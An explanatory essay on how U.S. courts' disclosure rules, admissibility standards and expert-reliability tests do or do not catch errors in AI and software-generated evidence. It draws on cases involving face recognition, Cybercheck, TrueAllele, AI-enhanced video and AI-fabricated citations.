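# Can the Adversarial Legal Process Catch Errors in Machine-Generated Evidence?

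## How courts test evidence, and where machine output enters

Machine-generated evidence is the output of a computer process that someone offers in court to prove a fact, such as a match between two faces, a DNA comparison, or a reconstruction of a car crash. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales use an adversarial system, in which two opposing parties gather the evidence and each tries to expose flaws in the other's. The parties are the prosecution and the defendant in a criminal case, while in a civil case one party sues the other. A neutral judge runs the proceedings and settles disputes about the law, but does not normally test machine output. Jurors decide what happened, or the judge does if there is no jury.

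This arrangement assumes that nobody has a stronger motive to find a mistake than the party it would hurt. But a judge knows little beyond what the parties bring up, so an error that neither of them raises will usually go uncorrected. Lawyers call the party offering an item of evidence its proponent and the other party, which does most of the checking, its opponent.

### Disclosure

A Maryland robbery case shows what that checking involves. On February 18, 2023, a man attacked and robbed a sales clerk at a phone store in Rockville. Police ran a still from the store's cameras through face-recognition software, which compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. The search led them to Craig Johnson. Officers watched his house, searched it and arrested him within three days of the robbery. Judge Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*,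 traced what happened to the match after the arrest.

Before trial, in a stage called disclosure or discovery, the parties must show each other some of the evidence they hold. In a criminal case, the prosecution has the heavier duty. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to turn over evidence that favors the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, and state rules often require more. A defendant who thinks something is missing can ask the judge to order prosecutors to produce it or to penalize them for withholding it. Prosecutors can ask the judge to protect trade secrets. Judges do not ordinarily see the police file, so they will not look for missing evidence unless a party asks.

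Eight days before trial, prosecutors first told Johnson's lawyer that police had used face recognition. He had made his discovery demands nearly a year earlier. When he asked for details, he got a three-page email with the store photo, two official photos of Johnson and some information about Johnson. Prosecutors said they had nothing else and did not know which program the police had used. They admitted breaking the disclosure rules. Johnson asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge offered a postponement instead, and Johnson, who had already spent a year in jail, turned it down.

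Maryland has since required prosecutors, under *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), to disclose any relevant use of face recognition, the systems and databases involved, and the results "that led to further investigative action". That wording may leave out the faces police passed over, which can matter a good deal. In a New Jersey murder case, one of two searches had ranked the defendant eighth out of ten, so the software had rated other people as closer matches. Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, held for a unanimous state Supreme Court that prosecutors had to identify the software and show how police had used it, but did not yet have to produce its source code.

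### The admissibility ruling

Once an opponent knows about an item of evidence, the next chance to stop it is to object to its admissibility. The judge decides whether to admit it. If the judge does, the jury decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it.

Judges seldom raise problems with evidence unprompted. Federal courts follow rules that Congress enacted in 1975, and many states have similar ones. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the current federal text. Under Rule 103, a party who challenges admitted evidence on appeal must have objected to it in time and stated the ground. If nobody objects, the jury hears the evidence, and an appeals court will normally intervene only for a plain error that affects a substantial right.

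If prosecutors had wanted to show Johnson's jury the match, his lawyer could have objected that they had not authenticated it. To do so, they would have had to show that it was what they said it was, the result of a search that police ran on that photograph. This test is easy to pass, and testimony from a detective who saw the result appear on the screen would probably be enough.

He might also have objected that the evidence was hearsay. The hearsay rule generally excludes a person's out-of-court statement when a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, because the opponent cannot question the absent speaker. The rule is poorly suited to machine output. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, thought it probably does not apply to AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process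 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The rule can still exclude an analyst's written comments on a match, because a person made them.

The remaining objection concerns who is testifying. A lay witness tells the court what they saw or heard. An expert witness has specialized knowledge and may offer opinions based on it if the judge finds those opinions reliable under Rule 702. Courts once got such knowledge from specially chosen jurors or from advisers they called themselves. According to the legal scholar Nathan Rouse in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), historians usually trace the expert who testifies for one side to a 1782 English case about a decaying harbor. Today, the check on a hired expert is largely an expert hired by the other side, if that side can find and pay for one.

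To rule on objections like these, the judge has to settle some preliminary facts under one of two standards of proof. Authentication falls under the lower one, "evidence sufficient to support a finding". The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact, then leaves the jury to decide whether it is true. The higher standard, which applies to the reliability of an expert's method, is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the judge must be persuaded that the fact is more likely true than not.

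A judge who suspects that a printout is not genuine must still treat it as authenticated if a reasonable juror could believe the officer who vouches for it. But a judge who thinks the method behind the printout probably does not work must exclude an expert opinion that rests on it. A proponent can therefore prove that a result came from a machine without proving anything about the machine's accuracy.

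The lower standard exists out of respect for the jury. In a comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with the state's version of the rule, a drafting committee warns that letting judges decide such facts would severely limit the jury's job. Courts have sometimes confused the standards. Furman reported that some had treated requirements for admissibility as conditions of relevance, which need only the lower level of proof. With machine output, that mistake would be serious because it would leave the jury to decide how much weight to give a doubtful method.

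His committee has proposed writing the preponderance standard, which now rests on a 1987 Supreme Court decision, into the text of Rule 104. The proposal would also apply a single test to every question of relevance, whether "a reasonable person could find" the evidence relevant, as quoted in EDRM's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026). The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). Rule 901's low standard for authentication would not change.

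### Trial, verdict and appeal

Prosecutors never offered Johnson's match as evidence, so it faced none of these tests. The clerk, who had not identified him before trial, pointed him out in court and said she was completely certain. The detective testified that he had developed Johnson as a suspect, and the prosecutor did not ask how. Johnson's lawyer could have asked on cross-examination, when each side questions the other's witnesses. But the jury would then have learned that a computer had picked his client, and he had no basis for arguing that the computer was wrong. He challenged the clerk's identification instead. Johnson was missing several teeth, and the clerk could not remember whether the robber had any distinguishing features, but the judge refused to let Johnson show the jury his mouth. The trial took one day, and the jury convicted him.

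Rouse calls the general pattern "witness-washing". Police run an algorithm and feed its result into a human decision, such as a witness's choice from a photo lineup, and prosecutors present only the human decision. The court holds no hearing on the software because it doesn't know that software was used. Maryland's intermediate appeals court once gave this practice a legal basis. In a 2017 decision that Rouse quotes, it reasoned that "[r]eliability does not matter" when the computerized identification is not itself evidence.

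Errors are even harder to see after a verdict. Jurors ordinarily give no reasons, and a federal rule generally bars them from testifying about their deliberations to challenge the verdict. If they trusted a machine's output too much, the record will not show it. The losing side can ask the trial judge for a new trial, as Johnson did without success, or appeal.

Appeals judges do not hear the witnesses again. They review the trial judge's rulings on the written record, and mostly those that a party contested at the time. Johnson had contested the late disclosure, and in August 2025 he won in the same appeals court, since renamed, that had earlier said reliability did not matter. Nazarian wrote that everything in the investigation had flowed from the search, so the late disclosure mattered even though the jury never heard about the search. He also wrote that a postponement would not have helped,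 because prosecutors had no more information to give. The opinion is unreported, so it does not bind other Maryland courts.

A Florida defendant had lost a similar argument in *Lynch v. State* (2018). The trial court refused his request for the other photos that a face-recognition system had returned as possible matches. *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, a Columbia law journal note on the case, records that he was facing eight years in prison. The appeals court rejected his argument under *Brady*, which required him to show a reasonable probability that the photos would have changed the outcome. That is hard to show without seeing the photos. Johnson had the same problem, because the Maryland judges had too little information about the search to say whether it would have favored him. He won because Maryland's discovery rules gave him a second argument, one that did not depend on knowing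 what the missing material contained.

### Five ways AI enters a case

In Johnson's case, the software was used before the trial and out of the jury's sight. Courts also encounter AI more directly, and the safeguards that apply depend on how it reaches the court.

An expert may present the output of a program, such as Furman's example of a machine-learning program that measures how similar two works of art are. The judge examines the expert's reliance on the program under Rule 702, and the opponent can question the expert.

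A proponent may instead offer the output without an expert, either by filing a written certification of the process or by calling a lay witness who, as Furman put it, merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover either case, and a proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap.

Police officers and experts also sign reports drafted with AI. The court then treats the report as the signer's own statement, so the hearsay rule applies and the opponent can cross-examine the signer. But the signer may no longer know which sentences the software wrote, and the report may contain no sign that AI was used.

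*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes acknowledged AI output, whose proponent openly says where it came from, from deepfakes, which are recordings, images or documents that someone fabricates with AI and passes off as genuine. The National Center for State Courts uses the same division in its guidance for judges, which includes a bench card called *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* and a companion card on unacknowledged evidence. Disputes over acknowledged output are about reliability, while disputes over suspected deepfakes are about authentication. The low standard for authentication gives little protection against deepfakes, since a witness can sincerely vouch for a fake.

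Finally, lawyers and people representing themselves use AI to write legal arguments, which sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Although legal argument is not evidence, it is the best-recorded test of whether adversaries catch machine errors, because filings are usually public and anyone with a legal database can look up a citation. Nazarian pointed to a report that one trial court had decided a case on precedents that an AI had made up.

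### What it takes to catch an error

For the adversarial process to catch a machine's error, the opposing party must normally know that someone used a machine, contest the evidence, get access to what is needed to test it, and have the expertise to find the fault. They must then persuade the court.

An invented citation is about the easiest error for an opponent to catch. The opponent already has the filing, can check the citation in minutes, and needs no access to the software that wrote it. If opponents miss even these errors, we should not expect them to do better with a face-recognition search.

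Francisco Arteaga got further than most defendants do in challenging such a search. He learned that police had used one to name him as a suspect in an armed robbery, and his lawyers submitted an expert's declaration explaining why they needed the technical details. Judge Mawla (2023), writing for a New Jersey appeals court, ruled that he should have them. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reported that prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because police in New York had run the search, and that Arteaga pleaded guilty without them after nearly four years in jail.

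Access does little for a defense that lacks expertise. Tybear Miles's lawyer asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had won, including source code, but did not support the request with comparable expert evidence. At oral argument he told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

The last step is to persuade the court, and a defendant can do that without anyone finding the error. Johnson's lawyers convinced the appeals judges that he had never had a fair chance to test the match, but nobody in the case could tell whether the match was right.

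## Access to the machine through disclosure and source-code review

Craig Johnson's lawyer asked how police had matched his client's face and got a three-page email in reply. A lawyer's right to demand more depends on the kind of case and on who holds the information. In the United States, a company suing over a contract can usually find out more about the other side's software than a criminal defendant can about the software used to produce the evidence against them.

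### What the rules let a party demand

In a federal civil case, an expert hired to testify must normally provide a written report under Rule 26 of the civil rules, giving every opinion, the reasons for it, and the facts or data the expert considered. If the expert used a program, that should include the program's inputs and outputs. Under Rule 34, each party can request documents and data from the other and ask to inspect, test or sample them. The parties can also question witnesses under oath before trial. A subpoena, a demand backed by the court, extends these powers to a software vendor that is not part of the lawsuit. Judges can refuse requests whose cost is out of proportion to the case.

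Criminal defendants have fewer discovery tools. Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules entitles them, on request, to the results of scientific tests, to documents and objects that matter to the defense, and to a statement of what each prosecution expert will say and why. Since 2022, that statement has had to be complete rather than a summary. But Rule 16 covers only what the government has or controls, and defendants can rarely question witnesses before trial.

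The *Brady* duty to hand over favorable evidence applies even without a request and covers police files as well as the prosecutor's own. An email in which a detective doubts a tool's accuracy might qualify. A log that contains an error might too, but prosecutors won't know to hand it over if nobody has read it. Defendants can subpoena the vendor, though in federal court they must specify what they want and show that it is relevant and likely to be admissible, which is hard to do for a product they have never seen.

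| Item | What an opponent can learn from it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Whether anyone tested this version, and whether the operator changed a threshold | The police, laboratory or expert using the tool |
| Logs | What the operator entered, how many times they ran the tool, and which results they discarded | The user, the vendor or both |
| Validation studies (tests on samples whose true answer is known) | How often the tool was wrong, and on what kind of sample | The vendor or laboratory, unless published |
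| Training data | Whether the examples the tool learned from resemble this case | The vendor |
| Source code (the instructions programmers wrote) | Whether the program carries out the method the vendor describes | The vendor |
| Permission to run the tool | How often it errs on samples the opponent chooses | The vendor, and sometimes the user |

A New Jersey appeals court ordered thirteen items disclosed to Francisco Arteaga, including the face-recognition software's version, source code and error rates, how those rates were calculated, every edited copy of the photograph, and the full ranked list of candidates. The order did not include permission to run the software.

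### Trade secrets and protective orders

Vendors often object that their code is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A judge can address this concern with a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The court can punish anyone who violates the order.

The terms of access to source code can make it nearly useless to the defense. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect. The vendor at first told the defense to read the code on a read-only iPad and take notes with pen and paper. A reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need more than eight years of full-time work to get through the program's roughly 170,000 lines. Skilled lawyers from across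 the country eventually won better terms, but few defendants have such help.

Some vendors argue that courts should not order disclosure at all. Their best point is that a leak cannot be undone, and that the few people able to review the code may later work for a competitor. Abebe and colleagues reply that trade secrecy should never block a defendant's access to relevant evidence, because a protective order can guard the vendor's interests. Civil courts already order companies to show their code to direct competitors on such terms, and a public defender is a much smaller commercial threat. If a vendor still refuses, prosecutors can do without the evidence. But this does not help when police used the tool only to find a suspect, because prosecutors then have nothing to withdraw.

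Secrecy also limits what an opponent can learn from published research. Some vendors refuse research licenses to academics who want to evaluate their tools, or use contracts to bar independent audits, while telling judges that the tools have passed peer review. Abebe and colleagues looked at eight validation studies of TrueAllele listed in a federal review. The vendor's chief executive co-authored seven, and the eighth acknowledged guidance from him and two employees. The studies may be right, but the list included no independent study that a defense expert could cite.

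### What courts in New Jersey ordered

New Jersey has gone further than most states in opening software to review. In *State v. Chun* (2008), drunk-driving defendants challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine that the state was introducing. Its manufacturer, Draeger, eventually let outside reviewers examine the code. The defense's reviewers criticized much of the programming, while Draeger's concluded that the machine worked.

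The state Supreme Court found the Alcotest reliable enough to use but ordered changes, including a fix for a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the allotted memory can hold. The error could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample, which was required only if the first two differed too much. Testing the machine on pairs of matching samples would therefore not have triggered it.

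In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a defendant accused of murder asked for TrueAllele's code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to admit. The trial judge refused, but an appeals court reversed and ordered access under a protective order. It would not rely on the vendor's assurances and published studies to show that the code correctly carried out the science. The court told judges facing such requests to consider whether the defense had shown, with expert support, that it needed the code, how specific the request was, and how the court could protect the vendor. It left the program's reliability to be decided at the later hearing.

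In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the court applied similar reasoning to face-recognition software, but prosecutors never supplied the details, so no review followed. Of the three cases, only *Chun* led to the discovery of a known fault and a court order to repair it. *Chun* involved a device used across the state and many defendants with a common interest in challenging it, which made a long and expensive review worthwhile.

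### Cybercheck

Prosecutors in Summit County, Ohio, relied on Cybercheck, a tool whose workings they could not obtain themselves. It was supposed to work out where a person had been from traces they left online. Its creator, Adam Mosher, explained it to a jury in a murder trial described in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024). He said that phone apps constantly try to connect to wireless networks, which have physical locations. Cybercheck built a "cyber profile" of a person from email addresses, social media accounts and similar information, then used attempted connections to place that profile on a map. Mosher said it worked even on prepaid phones with no subscriber records.

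He put Cybercheck's accuracy above 90%, according to a news summary from NCJA, a criminal justice association. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that nearly 300 agencies in 40 states had used it in almost 8,000 cases by 2023.

At Adarus Black's trial, Mosher testified that the tool had placed Black and another man together near the scene of a drive-by shooting when it happened. The jury convicted Black, who argued on appeal that nobody had properly tested the technology. Because he had not raised the issue at trial, the judges reviewed it only for plain error. They assumed, without deciding, that the testimony was improper, and upheld the conviction because other evidence pointed to Black. Witnesses had seen him leave a party with the driver shortly before the shooting, and he evaded police for 19 months afterward.

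Lawyers for Javion Rankin, another murder defendant, objected before trial. In June 2023 they asked for the software, the data behind the report's accuracy figures, and a list of cases in which Mosher had testified. The judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the software, algorithms and data. Prosecutors said they had supplied or would supply everything except the algorithms, which they could not get, and the judge excluded the evidence.

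But the judge had also tried to reproduce Cybercheck's findings herself with Google, and she put images from her search in the order. The appeals court overturned the order in *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* (FindLaw), holding that a trial judge may not investigate the facts independently. It sent the case back for her to apply the disclosure rules to the evidence in the record. As the appeal was getting under way, she released Rankin to house arrest with a GPS monitor, according to WKYC, a Cleveland television station.

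A week earlier, in *State v. Carr* (2024), the same Ohio appeals court had reversed a similar order. One of two brothers charged with murder had asked for Cybercheck's code and data four months before trial, but the brothers did not ask the judge to enforce the request until two weeks before trial. At a hearing, Mosher said he would not "blindly send [that information] off, even under a protective order". In another case, he had offered to spend days showing defense experts how the technology worked. The judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce the material and excluded the evidence when they did not.

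The appeals judges thought this too severe, since the trial judge could have postponed the trial, held a hearing on the method, or let the parties subpoena Mosher. They did not decide whether prosecutors had a duty to get the material. Ohio's rule covers anything "reasonably available to the state", and Cybercheck sold only to law enforcement. The judges saw an argument that such a company acts as an arm of the state, so its code and data should count as available to prosecutors. A ruling to that effect would let defendants demand what vendors hold, at least in Ohio.

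Defense teams found problems with Cybercheck without access to its code. In an Akron murder case, a forensics firm compared two Cybercheck reports that were identical except for their dates. According to The Week, the firm called it "implausible" that the same wireless routers had picked up the same profile at the same time, and the same number of times, on two different days. The Carr brothers' lawyers also gave the judge a transcript and other court papers that raised doubts about Mosher's qualifications and his earlier sworn testimony. These checks required only multiple reports and some knowledge of Mosher's statements elsewhere. They gave good reason to distrust Cybercheck but could not show how often it was wrong.

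A New York judge also barred Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to coverage in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. State police nevertheless cited Cybercheck when they arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for a murder committed twenty years earlier. For *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) obtained messages showing that a police investigator and Mosher knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. By then Mosher also faced accusations of perjury in another state. The special prosecutor on the case said she had "not relied" on Cybercheck.

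An unnamed official told Gomez that the technology could not apply to a case that old. Mosher's account in Ohio supports this, because he described the technology as relying on smartphone apps, and few people carried smartphones in 2003.

The court never let the jury hear the Cybercheck evidence, which News 12 reported had been found unreliable. Holley's first trial ended without a verdict in April 2025, and a second jury acquitted him on March 18, 2026. *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026) quotes jurors as saying the prosecution's case had "a lot of holes". By then Holley had spent more than two years in jail. The process caught a doubtful tool in time for the trial, but only after he had been arrested. The judge in the same case admitted results from TrueAllele without a hearing, according to *New York v Edward Holley*, a page by the program's vendor, Cybergenetics.

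### Running the tool on chosen inputs

The Ohio disputes were mostly about code and data, but a fairly simple experiment could have tested Cybercheck's main claim. Volunteers could have carried phones around Akron and recorded where they went. Experts could then have used Cybercheck to locate the volunteers and counted its mistakes.

Abebe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check whether source code correctly implements a program's stated method without learning how often the method gives a wrong answer. Code review is even less informative for machine learning systems, because much of what they do depends on numbers learned from data, often millions of them. Programmers did not write those numbers and cannot read them like instructions.

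A validation study measures errors only on the samples its designers choose. Suppose a DNA program is right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. Its overall accuracy would not help a defendant whose sample is in that 1%. Abebe and colleagues therefore propose "robust adversarial testing", in which the defense picks the test samples and decides what counts as a pass.

The defense would start by assembling a "data universe", ideally a record of every kind of input the tool might be given, with the correct answer for each. No such record exists, so the defense would pool samples from existing validation studies. For DNA mixtures, a public database called PROVEDIt has several hundred samples.

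It then selects groups of samples that resemble the defendant's. If the crime-scene sample held about 100 picograms of DNA (trillionths of a gram), one group might contain every sample with 95 to 105 picograms. Another might contain mixtures from the same number of people, and a third might match on both.

Last, the defense chooses a measure of performance and a threshold, such as a maximum rate of wrongly linking people to samples they did not contribute to. In the paper's notation, *A* is the tool, *Q* is the distribution that a group of samples represents, and *F* is the whole family of such distributions. The tool passes if

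check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

A single failure fails the whole test, so a good average cannot make up for poor results on the samples most like the defendant's. A group too small to support a confident conclusion also counts as a failure. The party relying on the tool therefore bears the burden of missing data, which can be heavy. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples with no errors. Abebe and colleagues cite a federal review that found more than twenty factors affecting DNA software. Matching on every possible set of three factors out of twenty would produce 1,140 groups, and several hundred public samples could not fill them.

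A determined defense could therefore make almost any tool fail. Even a sound tool could fail by chance. With a 5% risk of failing each of twenty independent checks, it would fail at least one about 64% of the time. Abebe and colleagues accept that overly specific tests could rule out all statistical software. They rely partly on the ordinary rule against irrelevant evidence to restrain the defense, but leave open what happens when prosecutors dispute the defense's choices. A judge would have to decide which groups matter, probably after hearing from experts on both sides, and many defendants cannot afford an expert.

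Reading code is still useful because it can show which unusual inputs are worth testing, such as the third breath sample in *Chun*. Running the program then shows whether the suspected fault changes the answer. A defense team with enough money would want to do both.

### The case for glass boxes

Most of these disputes would be easier if opponents could follow a tool's reasoning. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal courts should expect glass-box models and make the government justify using anything else. A glass-box, or interpretable, model lets a person follow the steps from input to output, as with a short list of rules or a points system. A black box gives an answer without a usable account of how it was produced.

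With a glass box, a defendant can check his own case. If a clerk entered three past arrests instead of one, the defendant can see the mistake and work out what the score should have been. A validation study would not reveal the mistake, because the model itself worked correctly.

Garrett and Rudin also reject the idea that courts must give up accuracy to get transparency. Rudin and other researchers had found that a few rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. If simple rules do as well, it is hard to see how a court benefits from the secrecy. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing. Singh and Devi (2026) recount in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that the court acknowledged problems with transparency and warned judges not to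 base a sentence on the score alone.

Vendors reply that they could not recover the cost of building a tool that anyone could copy, and that complex models are sometimes better. The second argument is stronger for face recognition than for the problem Rudin studied, which involved a small table of facts about each person. The leading face-recognition systems are neural networks that work from raw images, and nobody has shown that a short list of rules can match them. Interpretable models would still need testing, since a formula that everyone can read may be wrong.

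Vendors also say that a tool's performance is what matters, and that validation can show it without anyone reading the code. Abebe and her co-authors largely agree that performance matters, which is why they want the defense to be able to run the software. Vendors that refuse research licenses deny people outside the company the access they would need to check its performance.

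## Expert witnesses who use AI, and the reliability test they must pass

An opponent who cannot examine a tool can still ask the judge to exclude the expert who relied on it. The expert's side must then show that the opinion is reliable, and a vendor's secrecy may make that harder. What that side must show depends on which of two tests the court uses.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court agreed, holding that a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field before a court can admit results from it. Several states, including New York and Washington, still apply this test. A judge using it only has to decide whether the relevant specialists accept a method,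 not whether the method is sound.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court required federal judges to assess the reliability of expert testimony themselves, a duty known as gatekeeping. The Court suggested that they ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. Judges may weigh these factors as the case requires. A 1999 decision extended the duty to experts outside science, such as engineers and accountants, and most states now have a similar test.

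Federal Rule 702 turns this duty into four requirements. A qualified expert may testify if:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

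A DNA program that works well on mixtures from two people might satisfy (c), but an expert who used it on a mixture from five people could still fail (d).

The proponent has to prove each point by a preponderance of the evidence, but Furman reported that for years many courts and lawyers treated these points as questions of weight for the jury. A judge who made this mistake would let the jury hear an opinion based on thin data and leave the opponent to attack it on cross-examination. In December 2023, an amendment put the standard into the rule itself, which now requires the proponent to show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets all four requirements.

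### Where the Daubert factors strain

An expert can test software fairly easily by running it on samples with known answers, but the results apply only to the version tested. Companies update the models behind their chatbots, and the version an expert used in the spring may be gone by a hearing in the fall. Chatbots also usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers minutes apart. A careful tester could record the version, ask each question a hundred times and report how much the answers vary. If the expert kept no record of the version or the question, the opposing side cannot repeat the expert's work.

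Peer review is weaker evidence of reliability when outsiders cannot use the product, and a published study may describe an older version than the one used in the case.

An error rate depends on the task and on the samples used to measure it. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Even at that low rate, a search of ten million photographs would return about ten strangers. A rate measured on passport photographs may not hold for a dark still from a ceiling camera. For a general chatbot, a single error rate means very little, because the user can ask it to do almost anything.

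Standards for using these tools are often missing. *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026), a post on Drug & Device Law, a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, describes a 2022 case over a data breach at Marriott hotels. An expert fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go". The judge found that the expert's untested belief that the model fitted the case was not enough under Rule 702.

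Some experts cannot explain how their tools work. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes a Delaware patent case, *Jackson v. NuVasive*, in which a damages expert used two commercial products to value eight patents. He did not know how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores, and it had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents in dispute. He understood the other, IPlytics, but had given its inputs equal weight without a reason. One input was the number of inventors, which the judge considered a dubious sign of a patent's value. The judge could see that fault only because the formula was open to inspection. The court excluded the testimony.

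### An enhanced video

The question of whose acceptance counts toward general acceptance became important in a Washington murder case. Joshua Puloka killed three people during a bar fight. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, a summary for law students, he said he had tried to calm things down, then fired in self-defense and hit two bystanders by accident. A bystander's iPhone captured about ten blurry seconds of the shooting. The defense hired an expert to enhance the footage with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to *When AI Invents the Pixels* in Criminal Legal News.

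Enhancement software of this kind uses the images it has learned from to predict what a sharper picture would probably look like. A plausible guess is good enough for a film, but in a trial about who threatened whom, a few guessed pixels could look like a weapon.

After a *Frye* hearing, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version of the video in March 2024. According to *Artificial . . . evidence?*, by the law firm Duane Morris, film-makers used Topaz widely, but he held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, which had not accepted it. He also worried about "a time-consuming trial within a trial" over how the model worked, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that jurors could still watch the original, which was already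 in evidence.

Under *Frye*, prosecutors did not have to prove that the software had added a false detail. The test can therefore keep out errors that nobody can find. It will also keep out some new tools that work, since specialists need time to accept them.

### A damages figure checked with Copilot

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge tested an expert's software himself (Schopf, 2024). He had to decide whether a trustee had cost her nephew money by keeping a house in the Bahamas that his father had left. The nephew's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold the house at the end of 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund.

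Ranson testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had typed, what sources Copilot had relied on or how it worked. Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund on December 31, 2004 would be worth on January 31, 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, Copilot returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

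Those answers are within about 0.3% of one another. Schopf wrote that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question, and a spreadsheet given the same numbers would return the same result every time. But three identical answers could still have been wrong. Checking Copilot's answers would have required calculating the value from the fund's actual returns, and Schopf did not report doing so.

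Schopf found no breach of duty by the trustee, and he had already rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to Copilot, so the use of Copilot did not decide the case. Ranson had started his calculation from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house. His second report left out the $485,000 the house eventually sold for, and he had skipped what he called the industry-standard analysis because it cost too much. The trust's accounts and Ranson's own testimony exposed these mistakes.

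Schopf nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that experts already have a duty to show their work, whether they used a spreadsheet or a chatbot. That duty would have been enough in Ranson's case. A separate duty to disclose matters more when nothing in a report suggests that AI was used, because the opponent may not think to ask about it.

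### Invented references

Some experts have been easier to challenge. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, in federal district court in Minnesota, two plaintiffs challenged a state law against political deepfakes. The state's attorney general submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The attorney general's office questioned Hancock only after the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the declaration contained fabricated material. He admitted that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had not checked its references, although he normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software.

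In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration and refused to consider a corrected one. She accepted that the mistake was innocent but wrote that it "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

Hancock stood by every proposition in the declaration, and Provinzino did not find any of them false. She declined to do a full *Daubert* analysis because evidence rules are looser at that early stage of a case. The plaintiffs also argued that a second expert, Jevin West, lacked a reliable method, but Provinzino admitted his declaration, quoting a 2002 appeals decision that treats the factual basis of an expert's opinion as a matter of credibility rather than admissibility. The drafters of the 2023 amendment had been trying to end that reading.

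A lawyer's use of AI produced a false reference in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many records of users' conversations Anthropic had to hand over. Anthropic relied on a declaration about sample sizes by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists. At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' lawyer said that an article she cited did not exist and that the journal had confirmed this, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*. He thought Chen had probably used AI to draft the declaration.

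Anthropic's lawyers gave a different explanation. *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), a sworn statement, says that a colleague found a real article through Google and that Dukanovic asked Claude to format the citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Her team opened the link, read the article and corrected the page numbers, but did not notice the other errors. She added that they could have fixed the citation if the publishers' lawyers had raised the problem when they found it. An opponent has little reason to do that, because the error is more useful to the opponent at a hearing.

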